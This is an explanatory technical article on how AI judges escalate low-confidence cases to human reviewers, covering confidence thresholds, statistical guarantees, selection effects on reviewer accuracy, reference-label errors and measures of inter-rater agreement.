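# How reliable human reviewers are on cases escalated by AI judges

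## How AI judges hand cases to human reviewers

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use AI judges because most teams can't afford to pay people to compare a million pairs of chatbot answers, and to pay them again for every new model. AI judges also make mistakes, but some of these mistakes come with a low confidence score, which can serve as a warning. One common design keeps the judge's answer when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to people, which is called escalation. A reviewer is the person who decides an escalated case. The full pool is every case before any escalation, and the final label is the recorded answer, whether it came from the judge or from a reviewer.

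### One case from start to finish

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives an example with two chatbot answers to the question "Who is Nicola Tesla?" Assistant A gives a four-word answer, "a great electrical engineer". Assistant B writes a paragraph about alternating current, radio waves and the Tesla coil, and refers to Tesla as "she". The AI judge reads the question and both answers, then returns a verdict (B is better) and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

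If the score is 0.9 and the team's threshold is 0.8, the verdict "B is better" becomes the final label. In a similar case in the original experiment, the confidence of Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, was high enough for its verdict to be final.

If the score is 0.6 instead, the system sets the verdict aside and puts the question and the two answers in a reviewer's queue. Depending on how the team built the queue, the reviewer may also see the verdict, the judge's reasoning, or a deferral message saying that the AI judge declined to decide. The reviewer's choice of A or B becomes the final label.

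The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Another comes from asking the model how sure it is. Jung and colleagues found that both were far too high. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people about 72% of the time, and its probabilities differed from the real rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average. Their replacement, Simulated Annotators, prompts the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one real annotator's choices, and averages the resulting probabilities. Confidence drops when the simulated annotators disagree. This method cut the average gap to just under 10 points.

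Even the better score separates good verdicts from bad ones only roughly. When one GPT-4-turbo verdict that people agreed with and one that they disputed are picked at random, the agreed one scores higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A reviewer's queue therefore includes many cases that the judge got right and misses some that it got wrong.

Besides low confidence, disagreement between the judge and a human reviewer can trigger escalation. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed process in which the judge and a first human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their answer is the final label. Otherwise, the conversation goes to another reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning. These cases are difficult in a different sense from low-confidence ones,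 because a person has already read each one and disagreed with the judge.

### The selective evaluation rule and its guarantee

Jung and colleagues write the keep-or-abstain decision as a short rule. Let $f(x)$ be the verdict on case $x$, $c(x)$ the confidence score and $\lambda$ the threshold:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \lambda \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

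The empty set stands for abstention. A high $\lambda$ keeps few verdicts and mostly good ones; a low $\lambda$ keeps more of everything. What *Trust or Escalate* adds is a way to choose $\lambda$ so that the kept verdicts come with a guarantee:

$$P\big(f(x) = y_{human} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $y_{human}$ is the human answer and $\alpha$ is the rate of disagreement the user will tolerate. The inequality holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ allows for the chance that the sample used to set the threshold is unrepresentative.

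To find $\lambda$, a team first collects a small calibration set with human labels (500 cases in the main chatbot experiment). It starts from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge's verdict differs from the human label among the cases that meet it. In a small sample, the observed disagreement rate can be lower than the true rate, so the team uses an upper confidence bound from the binomial distribution instead. If 200 cases meet a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 10 of them, the observed rate is 5%, but the bound for $\delta = 0.1$ is about 7.6%. The team then lowers the threshold step by step and stops at the last value before the bound rises above $\alpha$.

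Jung and colleagues tested the method in *Trust or Escalate*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used 5,200 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots, and set a target of 85% agreement with people. GPT-4-turbo alone, with no option to abstain, reached about 78%. A chain of three judges, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with $\delta = 0.1$.

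But it met that target on 63.2% of the cases. The other 36.8% got no label at all. "Escalate" in this paper means passing a case to a stronger language model, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the word the same way. When the last model in the chain of Jung and colleagues is still unsure, the procedure ends. A team that wants those cases labelled has to add people itself, and the guarantee does not reach them. The limit is visible in the formula, in the condition after the vertical bar. If the judge keeps a share $q$ of the full pool, the accuracy of the final labels is

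$$A_{final} = q \cdot A_{kept} + (1 - q) \cdot A_{reviewers}$$

where $A_{reviewers}$ is the reviewers' accuracy on the escalated cases. The guarantee puts a floor under $A_{kept}$, measured against human answers, and leaves $A_{reviewers}$ entirely open.

A stricter guarantee makes this gap larger. In one test, Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and evaluated answers from another. The judges kept 91.4% of cases when the target was 75% agreement, but only 31.8% when it was 90%. A cautious team that picked the higher target would get more than two thirds of its final labels from human reviewers, about whom it had no guarantee.

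Newer methods have the same limit. *SCOPE* (2026) controls the error rate among accepted judgments in pairwise comparisons. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) treats human review of the remaining pairs as optional. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an unsure judge search the web and try again before it abstains, which resolves many cases. They flag the rest "for human review", but a footnote explains that they did not implement any human review and that the phrase means they excluded those cases from the automated evaluation.

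### What counts as a right answer

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference label, the answer that an evaluator treats as correct. The label can come from an answer key for a trivia question, but no key exists for a question like "which of these two replies is better?", so evaluators ask people.

In the Tesla example, every annotator who compared the two replies preferred B, so B is the reference label, even though B gets Tesla's sex wrong. The label is a sound record of what people prefer, which is enough for the guarantee of Jung and colleagues because that guarantee is about agreement with people. It would be a doubtful record of which answer is more factual. Anyone who audits an escalation process should find out early whether the reference labels are meant to capture preference or factual accuracy.

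When several people label one case, the reference is usually the majority label, the answer most of them gave. Jung and colleagues define $y_{human}$ this way, but their Chatbot Arena data had only one human answer per comparison, so the "majority" in the 85% result above is one person's answer.

Inter-rater agreement measures how often people who work independently give the same answer to the same case. Suppose three reviewers answer B, B and A. Jung and colleagues measure the share of reviewers who chose the majority label, which here is two thirds. Counting the share of pairs that agree instead gives one third, because only one of the three possible pairs gave the same answer. With two options and three reviewers, the first measure can never fall below two thirds, so it looks high even when reviewers are close to guessing.

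High agreement does not establish accuracy, because reviewers can share a mistake. Even reference labels that people have checked can contain many errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. It found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the 275 FOLIO entries checked and in 42 of 100 MALLS entries, which came from a portion that the dataset's makers had declared human-checked. Correcting the references was enough to raise the measured accuracy of one model, Gemma 4, on FOLIO from 50.9% to 74.2%.

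The same problem affects the measurement of AI judges. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if an evaluator treats one annotator's label as the truth, the judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with that annotator. An evaluator who knows the annotator's own error rates can correct for this, but only if the judge's and annotator's errors are independent given the true answer. That assumption is doubtful for difficult cases, where the same detail can mislead both. In its discussion of clinical evaluation, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says that calling human labels the gold standard is "a pragmatic choice rather than a settled fact".

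### The assumption about human answers

Escalation improves the final labels only if reviewers are more accurate than the judge on the cases they receive. Arguments for escalation mostly assume this. The weaker version of the assumption is that human answers are as good on escalated cases as on other cases, and the stronger version is that they are always correct. Neither is obviously true, because these cases were escalated for the judge's low confidence, and cases that are hard for the judge may well be hard for people too.

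A team makes the weak form of the assumption when it checks its reviewers on a random sample of the full pool and applies the resulting accuracy to the escalated cases. Evaluators make a related assumption when they run the AI judge over a dataset that people have already labelled, treat the low-confidence cases as if they had gone to reviewers, and use the annotators' old answers as the reviewers' decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical way to evaluate systems that withhold uncertain predictions. This method assumes that people who learn that the AI has abstained decide exactly as they would with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians and found that their pattern of errors changed.

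Reused labels have some value because they come from real people judging the same cases, so if a case is hard for humans, some of that difficulty shows up in the numbers. But the labels don't reflect the working conditions of escalation, where reviewers face a queue of mostly doubtful cases, with a deferral message at the top of the screen and perhaps the judge's verdict next to it.

An evaluation that uses the reference label in place of a reviewer's decision assumes that the reviewer is always right, even on difficult cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which studies when an ordinary classifier should pass cases to people, explicitly assumes that its reviewers label every case correctly. The paper's reason is that reviewer error would obscure the effects of threshold and budget, which it sets out to study. This seems reasonable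 for a theoretical paper.

The assumption that human reviewers are right matters more when a guarantee depends on it. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a human, depending on how uncertain the system is. Its task is labelling in general, with no AI judge, but the routing is the same. It measures error against the human's answer, so every item that goes to a human counts as error-free by definition. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the paper reports an average error of 4.0% against a limit of 5%, and a saving of 78.5% compared with having humans label everything. For this result, the benchmark's answer key was used in place of human reviewers, with each answer counted as 32,768 tokens. The proof also assumes that moving an item from the reasoning model to a human never raises the error, but with real reviewers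 it can, whenever the model was right and the person is wrong.

The work of Brunello and colleagues again comes closest to an AI judge with human reviewers. After correcting their two datasets, they asked how much human effort a judge could have saved. A language model marks each formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and a reviewer then works through the formulas, starting with the most suspect. On FOLIO, reviewing 20% of the entries in this order brings the dataset to 90% accuracy, compared with 76% in random order. However, the reviewer is a simulated "perfect annotator" that uses the corrections already made to fix every wrong entry it reaches.

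Two people with training in logic made those corrections and cross-checked each other's work. They disagreed about whether the original formula was right on 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries, and discussed each disagreement until they reached consensus. The perfect annotator therefore represents the agreed judgment of two specialists, while a single reviewer would have had to settle the disputed entries alone. The order of the queue makes this worse because, apart from malformed outputs, the first entries are the ones the model marked as uncertain or ambiguous. The specialists had disagreed even more often about whether a sentence was ambiguous, on 10.2% of FOLIO entries and 13% of MALLS entries.

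## Measuring reviewer accuracy on escalated cases

In the formula for the final labels, $A_{reviewers}$ should be reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases rather than on a random sample of the full pool, because the AI judge does not escalate cases at random.

### The selection effect

Let $a(x)$ be the probability that a reviewer answers case $x$ correctly. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the judge escalates the case and 0 if it keeps it. The average of $a(x)$ over the full pool is $A_{pool}$, and the average of $s(x)$ is the escalation rate, $1 - q$. Reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases is the average of $a(x)$ over only those cases where $s(x) = 1$:

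$$A_{reviewers} = \frac{E[a(x)\,s(x)]}{1 - q}$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The numerator is therefore $A_{pool}(1 - q) + \text{Cov}(a, s)$, and dividing by the escalation rate gives

$$A_{reviewers} = A_{pool} + \frac{\text{Cov}(a, s)}{1 - q}$$

The covariance is negative when the judge tends to escalate the cases that reviewers get wrong. Reviewers are then less accurate on the queue than on the pool, even if they work just as carefully on both.

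Suppose a pool has 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones, and the judge escalates 10% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones.

| | Cases | Reviewer accuracy | Escalated | Escalated and answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 85% | 80 | 68 |
| Hard | 200 | 65% | 120 | 78 |
| All | 1,000 | 81% | 200 | 146 |

Reviewers get 146 of the 200 escalated cases right, or 73%, compared with 81% on the pool. The formula also gives a fall of 8 points, since the covariance is $0.146 - 0.81 \times 0.2 = -0.016$ and dividing it by the escalation rate of 0.2 gives $-0.08$.

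An 8-point error in estimating reviewer accuracy on a fifth of the cases shifts the estimated accuracy of the final labels by only 1.6 points, but it can reverse the decision to escalate at all. If the judge's own verdicts are right on 75% of these 200 cases, a team that believes its reviewers are right on 81% will think escalation helps, when the reviewers are right on only 73% and are making the labels slightly worse.

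The drop in accuracy also depends on the threshold. If the team lowers it until the judge escalates only 2% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones, the queue shrinks to 76 cases, 60 of them hard, and accuracy falls to 69%. So a team that changes its threshold has to measure its reviewers' accuracy again.

Reviewer accuracy doesn't fall on escalated cases if the covariance is zero. This happens if people find every case equally hard, or if the difficulty of a case for people is unrelated to the judge's uncertainty about it. In the example, if the judge escalated 20% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, reviewers would still be 81% accurate. Accuracy can also be higher on escalated cases if the judge is mostly uncertain about cases that people find easy. If it escalates 22% of the easy cases and 12% of the hard ones, reviewers are about 83% accurate on the queue.

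### How far accuracy falls in experiments

The formula doesn't determine the sign of the covariance on a real task, so it has to be measured. The most direct measurement comes from Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. Three trained fact-checkers labelled every sentence, and their majority label served as the reference.

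The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a rating. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and kept the outputs that passed a format check, about 33 on average. The most common rating became the verdict, and its share of those outputs became the confidence score. With two possible ratings, the score runs from 0.5 to 1.

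The reviewers were 475 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants for studies. In the first experiment, they researched the sentences online without help from the AI. Each sentence received about five or six human ratings, and the majority label counted as the human answer.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with confidence of at most 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 87.7% | 60.5% |
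| Human majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |

Human accuracy was about 9 points lower on the sentences where the judge had low confidence than it was overall, while the judge's accuracy was 27 points lower. People were less accurate than the judge overall but more accurate on the low-confidence sentences. An appendix gives overall human accuracy as 84.7%, which would make the human drop about 13 points. People still did worse on low-confidence sentences after some months of practice. In a later round, individual raters with more experience of the task were right on 82.7% of all sentences and 74.1% of the low-confidence ones.

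Reviewers can only improve a label by overruling a wrong verdict, but the low-confidence sentences that the judge got wrong were also harder for people. In another round, individual raters working without AI help were right on about 61% of these sentences, compared with about 71% of the low-confidence sentences that the judge had labelled correctly.

Two features of the design probably make the reviewers look more accurate than they are. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave the best combined result on these same sentences, not on separate data, so part of the 11-point human lead may be luck. They also discarded any sentence that even one of the trained fact-checkers had marked as not requiring assessment, but in a live queue someone would have to decide those sentences too.

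The result is quite different on harder material. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 Prolific participants on questions from nine datasets, including long-document reading, graduate-level science and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The AI was GPT-5-mini, sampled 20 times per question. Dropping one dataset that the AI had nearly solved left 952 test questions. The human majority was right on 49.9% of these and the AI on 68.9%. On the 122 test questions in the group where the AI was least confident, people scored 28.4% and the AI 37.7%.

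Part of that 21-point fall in human accuracy comes from how the group was chosen. It includes the lowest-confidence 20% of questions from BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles that people did badly on, but only the lowest 10% from each of the other datasets. Reweighting the human scores to match that mix gives an expected accuracy of about 46%. This leaves a fall of perhaps 18 points within datasets, give or take about 8 because there are so few questions.

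Here, escalating to a person would usually have replaced a bad answer with a worse one. The participants were lay people, and their majority label was right only 12.5% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might have done much better, but many teams use reviewers with about this level of preparation.

Reviewer accuracy might fall least on the deception datasets. GPT-5-mini's confidence on these was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On one of them, Hidden Agenda, people tended to catch social manipulation while the AI caught technical threats, and people were slightly more accurate overall (83.3% against 81.7%). If human and AI errors overlap this little, the covariance could be close to zero. But a confidence score unrelated to the judge's errors is also a poor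 way to decide what to escalate.

A more subjective task provides some indirect evidence. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked people and GPT-5 which of two stories was closer to a third. GPT-5 matched people least often on the two kinds of comparison where people also agreed least with each other. These results can't be used to calculate reviewer accuracy, because the human answers are the only reference, but the pattern is what we would expect to see if the covariance were negative.

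### Selection also collects defective cases

Some cases are hard because their data is faulty. The question may leave out information needed to answer it, the file may cut off one of the two replies, or the reference label may be wrong. A judge has good reason to be unsure when the question or a reply is incomplete, so a confidence threshold tends to send these cases to reviewers. A wrong reference label makes a correct verdict count as an error, so selecting cases that the judge appeared to get wrong will also pick up mislabeled ones.

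The best-known recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, each with tests used to check whether a model's fix is correct. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having expert engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and remove the faulty ones. Three experts reviewed each problem independently, which is more checking than most reference labels get.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team then checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

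In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. For example, the tests for a problem from the Python tool pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that was not in the description. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

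Those flawed problems are about 82 of the original 500, or 16%. OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be higher, and the exact degree to which selection concentrated the flaws is unknown. Three reviewers let through a modest share of flawed problems, and filtering for difficulty then produced a subset in which most problems were flawed. The same mechanism applies to any human-validated set, although this benchmark uses automatic tests, with no AI judge or confidence score.

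OpenAI recommended that developers move to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later did a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, after the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* offers a closer parallel. It compares JEV, a cheap judge that returns a verdict and probabilities without any explanation, with the much more expensive GPT-6. One of its tests uses HaluEval, a dataset about whether an answer is supported by given evidence. A member of the research team, who could not see the labels or the judges' outputs, reviewed every answer in a subset of 240 that either judge had apparently got wrong. Both judges disagreed with the dataset's label on 26 of the reviewed answers. On 24 of those, the evidence did not support the label, so the judges had been right.

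Correcting the labels raised JEV's accuracy on the 240 answers from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, making GPT-6 the more accurate judge. However, the correction was one-sided. Apart from a few controls, the person checked only answers where at least one judge disagreed with the label, so any wrong label that both judges agreed with stayed in the data.

Some groups of hard cases contain mostly real judge errors rather than junk. The same researcher reviewed JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The two judges disagreed on 69 pairs, and the human check agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with JEV on one, so JEV's low score reflected real mistakes. A team has to look at its own queue to find out whether its hard cases are mostly junk or mostly judge errors.

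If the review form offers only A and B, a reviewer who meets a faulty case has to guess, and the guess enters the data as an ordinary answer. A third option, "this case is faulty", lets the team count these cases separately. The team should report the share of faulty cases next to the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. Reviewers will sometimes choose the third option to avoid hard work, so an expert should check a sample of the cases they mark as faulty.

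### Measuring accuracy on a live queue

To measure $A_{reviewers}$, the team needs reference labels for cases that the judge actually escalated. One source is seeding, where the team mixes cases with known answers into the ordinary queue and counts how often reviewers get them right. The seeded cases should look like the others, since people tend to take more care when they recognise a test.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on where the seeds come from. In the worked example above, seeds drawn at random from the full pool would give reviewers a measured accuracy of 81%, which is the mistake the measurement is supposed to avoid. Seeds chosen because their answers are obvious would give 85% or more. Good seeds are old escalated cases that experts have since settled. Even these are a little too easy, because the cases experts could not settle are excluded.

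Public benchmark items are a poor substitute for real escalated cases. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the fix or specific wording from some SWE-bench Verified problems, evidently because those problems were in the models' training data. A judge trained on the answer to a case is likely to be confident, so it would not normally escalate that case.

The second source is an expert panel, which labels a random sample of escalated cases after the reviewers finish. The panel should have more expertise or time than the reviewers, because otherwise the comparison only shows whether two similar groups agree. Each expert should record an answer alone before any discussion.

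The experts also need to work without seeing the judge's verdict or the reviewer's answer. A panel that sees the reviewer's answer will be inclined to accept it when the case is close, which inflates the reviewer's measured accuracy. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write bug-finding programs, is a good example of blind labelling. Three people labelled each item without seeing the judge's labels or reasoning, or knowing which model had produced the work. Their majority answer became the reference, and their original answers stayed on file.

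In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a human checker reviewed 163 disputed items across three datasets, along with 20 controls that neither judge had got wrong. Controls are a useful precaution because without them, experts who know how the sample was drawn can infer that something is wrong with every case they see. A panel that receives only cases where the reviewer and the judge disagreed has the same problem.

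For some tasks, later events show whether the reviewer was right. For example, a forecast comes true or doesn't, or a bug that the reviewer called harmless brings down the service. These outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, so they are the best reference where they exist. However, they can take months, and they usually cover an unrepresentative part of the queue, because a harmless bug rarely produces an event that anyone records.

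Whichever reference the team uses, it should also measure the same reviewers on a random sample from the full pool. Reviewers should see both samples in one queue, in mixed order, during the same weeks. If only one sample comes with a deferral message or the judge's verdict, any difference in accuracy could reflect that information as well as the difficulty of the cases. For this measurement, it is better to hide both the message and the verdict, even if reviewers normally see them, and to test their effect separately.

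*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) includes a small version of this comparison, using clinical-trial documents. Human experts checked the 40 items on which a language model was least confident and another 24 chosen at random. They confirmed the model's decision on 35 of the 40 and on all 24 random items. This measures the model's accuracy rather than the experts', but a team measuring its reviewers' accuracy would set up the same comparison.

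It also shows how little we can conclude from such small samples. If the five errors had been spread at random over all 64 items, the 24 items in the random group would have contained none of them about 9% of the time. Both experts also reviewed every item in the random group but split the low-confidence items between them, so the cases that most needed a second reader had only one.

### How many cases are enough

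Suppose reviewers are right on 70 of 100 escalated cases. The usual 95% margin of error for a share $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1 - p)}{n}}$$

which here gives about 9 points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Four times as many cases halve the margin, so 400 bring it down to 4.5 points.

The margin of error should be based on the number of different cases. If three reviewers answer the same 100 cases, their 300 answers are not independent. Using three reviewers reduces the effect of who happened to be on shift, but if the cases happen to be unusually hard, they are hard for all three. *JEV-as-a-Judge* handles a similar problem by resampling whole source questions when it computes its intervals, so two answers to one question never count as separate evidence.

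Scores for individual reviewers are much less precise. If a reviewer gets 70% of 20 seeded cases right, that score has a margin of error of 20 points on either side. A ranking of ten reviewers based on such scores will mostly reflect chance.

Detecting the selection effect takes even more cases, because both samples contribute sampling error. With 100 escalated cases and 100 from the full pool, the 8-point fall in the worked example has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the team could easily see no fall. The team would need about 430 cases in each sample for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

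The team can review fewer cases by sampling kept and escalated cases separately. A random sample of the full pool includes some escalated cases, which shrinks the measured difference in accuracy. With separate samples, the difference in the example grows to 10 points, since reviewers are right on 83% of the cases that the judge keeps, and about 265 cases of each kind are enough. The team can still estimate accuracy on the full pool by weighting the two results by $q$ and $1 - q$.

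### When the reference label is wrong

More cases reduce sampling error, but they do nothing about errors in the reference. Suppose a label has two possible values, reviewers are right with probability $a$, and the reference is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the reviewers. A reviewer matches the reference when both are right or when both are wrong, so measured accuracy is

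$$m = a(1 - \varepsilon) + (1 - a)\varepsilon$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is $0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time appear to be right 74% of the time. If the team knows $\varepsilon$, it can work backwards:

$$a = \frac{m - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Measured accuracy falls quickly as errors in the reference labels increase. If a reference with two possible labels were wrong in 42.5% of cases, the error rate Brunello and colleagues found in the FOLIO entries they checked, the same reviewers would appear about 54.5% accurate, barely better than chance.

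A faulty reference can also make a selection effect appear where none exists. Reference labels are usually less accurate on hard cases, for the same reasons that reviewers are. Suppose the reference is wrong on 5% of the full pool and 15% of the escalated cases, and the reviewers are right on 80% of both. Their measured accuracy is 77% on the full pool and 71% on the escalated cases. The team would report that its reviewers were 6 points less accurate on escalated cases, when the whole difference came from errors in the reference.

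These calculations fail if reviewers and the reference panel share mistakes, since a shared mistake counts as a correct answer. If reviewers are right on 80% of cases and the reference is wrong on 10%, measured accuracy can range from 70%, if reviewers made none of the reference's errors, to 90%, if they made all of them. The correction formula would move the 90% figure even further from the true 80%, by raising it to 100%.

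In the Google DeepMind result, the reference labels and the reviews both came from people who searched the web. The two groups may have shared some mistakes that the AI judge did not make, which would inflate the human figure of 71.3% relative to the judge's 60.5%. The judge had learned from human demonstrations, so it may have shared a few human mistakes too. Shared mistakes probably don't explain the whole 11-point lead, but they could explain a lead of 2 points.

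A team can estimate $\varepsilon$ by having a second, more careful panel blindly relabel a random subset of the reference cases. It should do this separately for the escalated cases and the random ones, because their error rates probably differ. The subset has to include cases where the reviewer and the reference agreed. If the panel relabels only disagreements, it will find the reference errors that lowered reviewers' measured accuracy but miss all the ones that raised it.

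## Measuring agreement between reviewers on escalated cases

Reference labels are slow to produce, and for some questions of preference no expert panel can settle the answer. Agreement is easier to measure because it only requires a second reviewer to answer the same case without seeing the first answer. It shows how much the final label depends on which reviewer gets the case, but not whether the label is right.

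### Agreement on kept and abstained cases

Jung and colleagues made the most direct comparison of agreement on escalated and other cases. They took 600 random pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena and had three to five people choose the better reply in each. The 21 annotators came from Prolific, had bachelor's degrees and had passed a short qualification test. Jung and colleagues then separated the pairs that their chain of AI judges had labelled, with the target set at 90% agreement, from those on which it had abstained. On average, 90.2% of a pair's annotators chose the majority label when the chain had labelled the pair, and 81.5% did when it had abstained.

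A gap this large would almost never arise by chance in a sample of this size. The replies' relative length and overlap in wording did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the judges don't seem to have abstained just because two replies looked alike.

Both figures have to be read against this measure's high floor. If three annotators flip coins, all three match a quarter of the time, and otherwise they split two to one. The average majority share is

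$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.75$$

With four or five coin-flippers, it is about 0.69. A share of 0.815 is therefore closer to guessing than to full agreement.

The share of annotator pairs that agree is easier to interpret than the majority share, because annotators who chose labels by coin flip would score 50% on average, however many there were. If every case had exactly three annotators, a majority share of $M$ would correspond to a pairwise agreement of $2M - 1$. Two annotators picked at random would then agree on about 63% of the abstained cases and 80% of the kept ones.

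These percentages are only illustrative, because some cases had four or five annotators. If every case had three, the variance of the majority share could not exceed 0.028, but Jung and colleagues report 0.031 for the abstained cases. The conversion can't be far off, though, because across every possible mix of three, four and five annotators, pairwise agreement lies between 63% and 75% on the abstained cases and between 80% and 87% on the kept ones.

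Using different numbers of reviewers can also make agreement appear to drop when it hasn't. If a team assigns three reviewers to ordinary cases and five to escalated ones, the majority share falls from 0.75 to 0.69 when everyone is guessing on both. The same effect is harder to notice when a team adds reviewers only to cases where the first two disagreed. It is safer to calculate pairwise agreement from the first two answers to every case.

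Two features of the study could have changed the size of the gap. Annotators could skip a comparison if they had no idea how to judge it, which probably removed some of the hardest cases and raised the measured agreement. The confidence score came from Simulated Annotators, which was designed to find cases that divide people, so a judge that measured confidence differently might show a smaller gap.

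People also disagree on some cases that AI judges decide themselves instead of escalating. In a related test, Mistral-7B was confident enough to choose between two summaries of a teenager's question about a first credit card, but only 60% of the human annotators preferred its choice.

A team needs about 100 cases of each kind, each answered by two reviewers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true figures on its own task are near 63% and 80%.

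### Correcting for chance

Two reviewers will agree on some cases by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two reviewers, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond luck they achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each reviewer assigned labels to cases at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

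Suppose two reviewers grade 100 answers as pass or fail and agree on 80. If each reviewer passes half the answers, $p_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ and kappa is 0.60. If each instead passes 90, $p_e = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa is about $-0.11$.

The negative value reflects a real problem. If each reviewer fails ten answers and they disagree on 20, they never fail the same answer, so all 80 agreements are passes. With the even split, both reviewers fail the same 40 answers.

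Kappa is misleading when a team compares groups of cases with different label mixes, and escalated cases often have a different mix from the full pool. Suppose 90% of the answers in the full pool deserve a pass, while the escalated ones are borderline and split evenly between pass and fail. Suppose also that the reviewers work independently and are equally accurate on answers that deserve a pass and answers that deserve a fail.

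| | Full pool | Escalated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that deserve a pass | 90% | 50% |
| Reviewer accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 74.5% |
| Agreement expected by luck | 70% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The reviewers are less accurate and agree less often on the escalated cases, yet kappa is higher. A team that looked only at kappa would conclude that its reviewers were more reliable on these difficult cases.

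Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem if the team randomises which reply appears as A, since that keeps the split between A and B verdicts close to 50/50. Kappa is then raw agreement on another scale, where 63% becomes 0.26 and 80% becomes 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of reviewers and can handle cases that some of them skipped. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall label mix, so it is just as sensitive to that mix.

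The effect is large in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, replicated labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies. They independently labelled 100 texts per study, following the same written rules. Pairs of coders agreed on 90% of texts when judging whether a text concerned commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37. They agreed on only 72% when judging whether a text concerned gun control, but alpha was higher, at 0.41. The main reason is that fewer than 14% of the commercial-issue labels were positive. Nakamura and colleagues point out that changing one label among 100 texts can shift alpha dramatically when the mix is this uneven.

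Two tasks can also have nearly the same kappa but different raw agreement. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled 100 chatbot replies to users who had challenged an earlier answer. The experts chose among three options for whose authority the reply relied on, and agreed on 82% of replies, with a kappa of 0.56. They chose among four options for what happened to the original claim, and agreed on 69%, with a kappa of 0.54.

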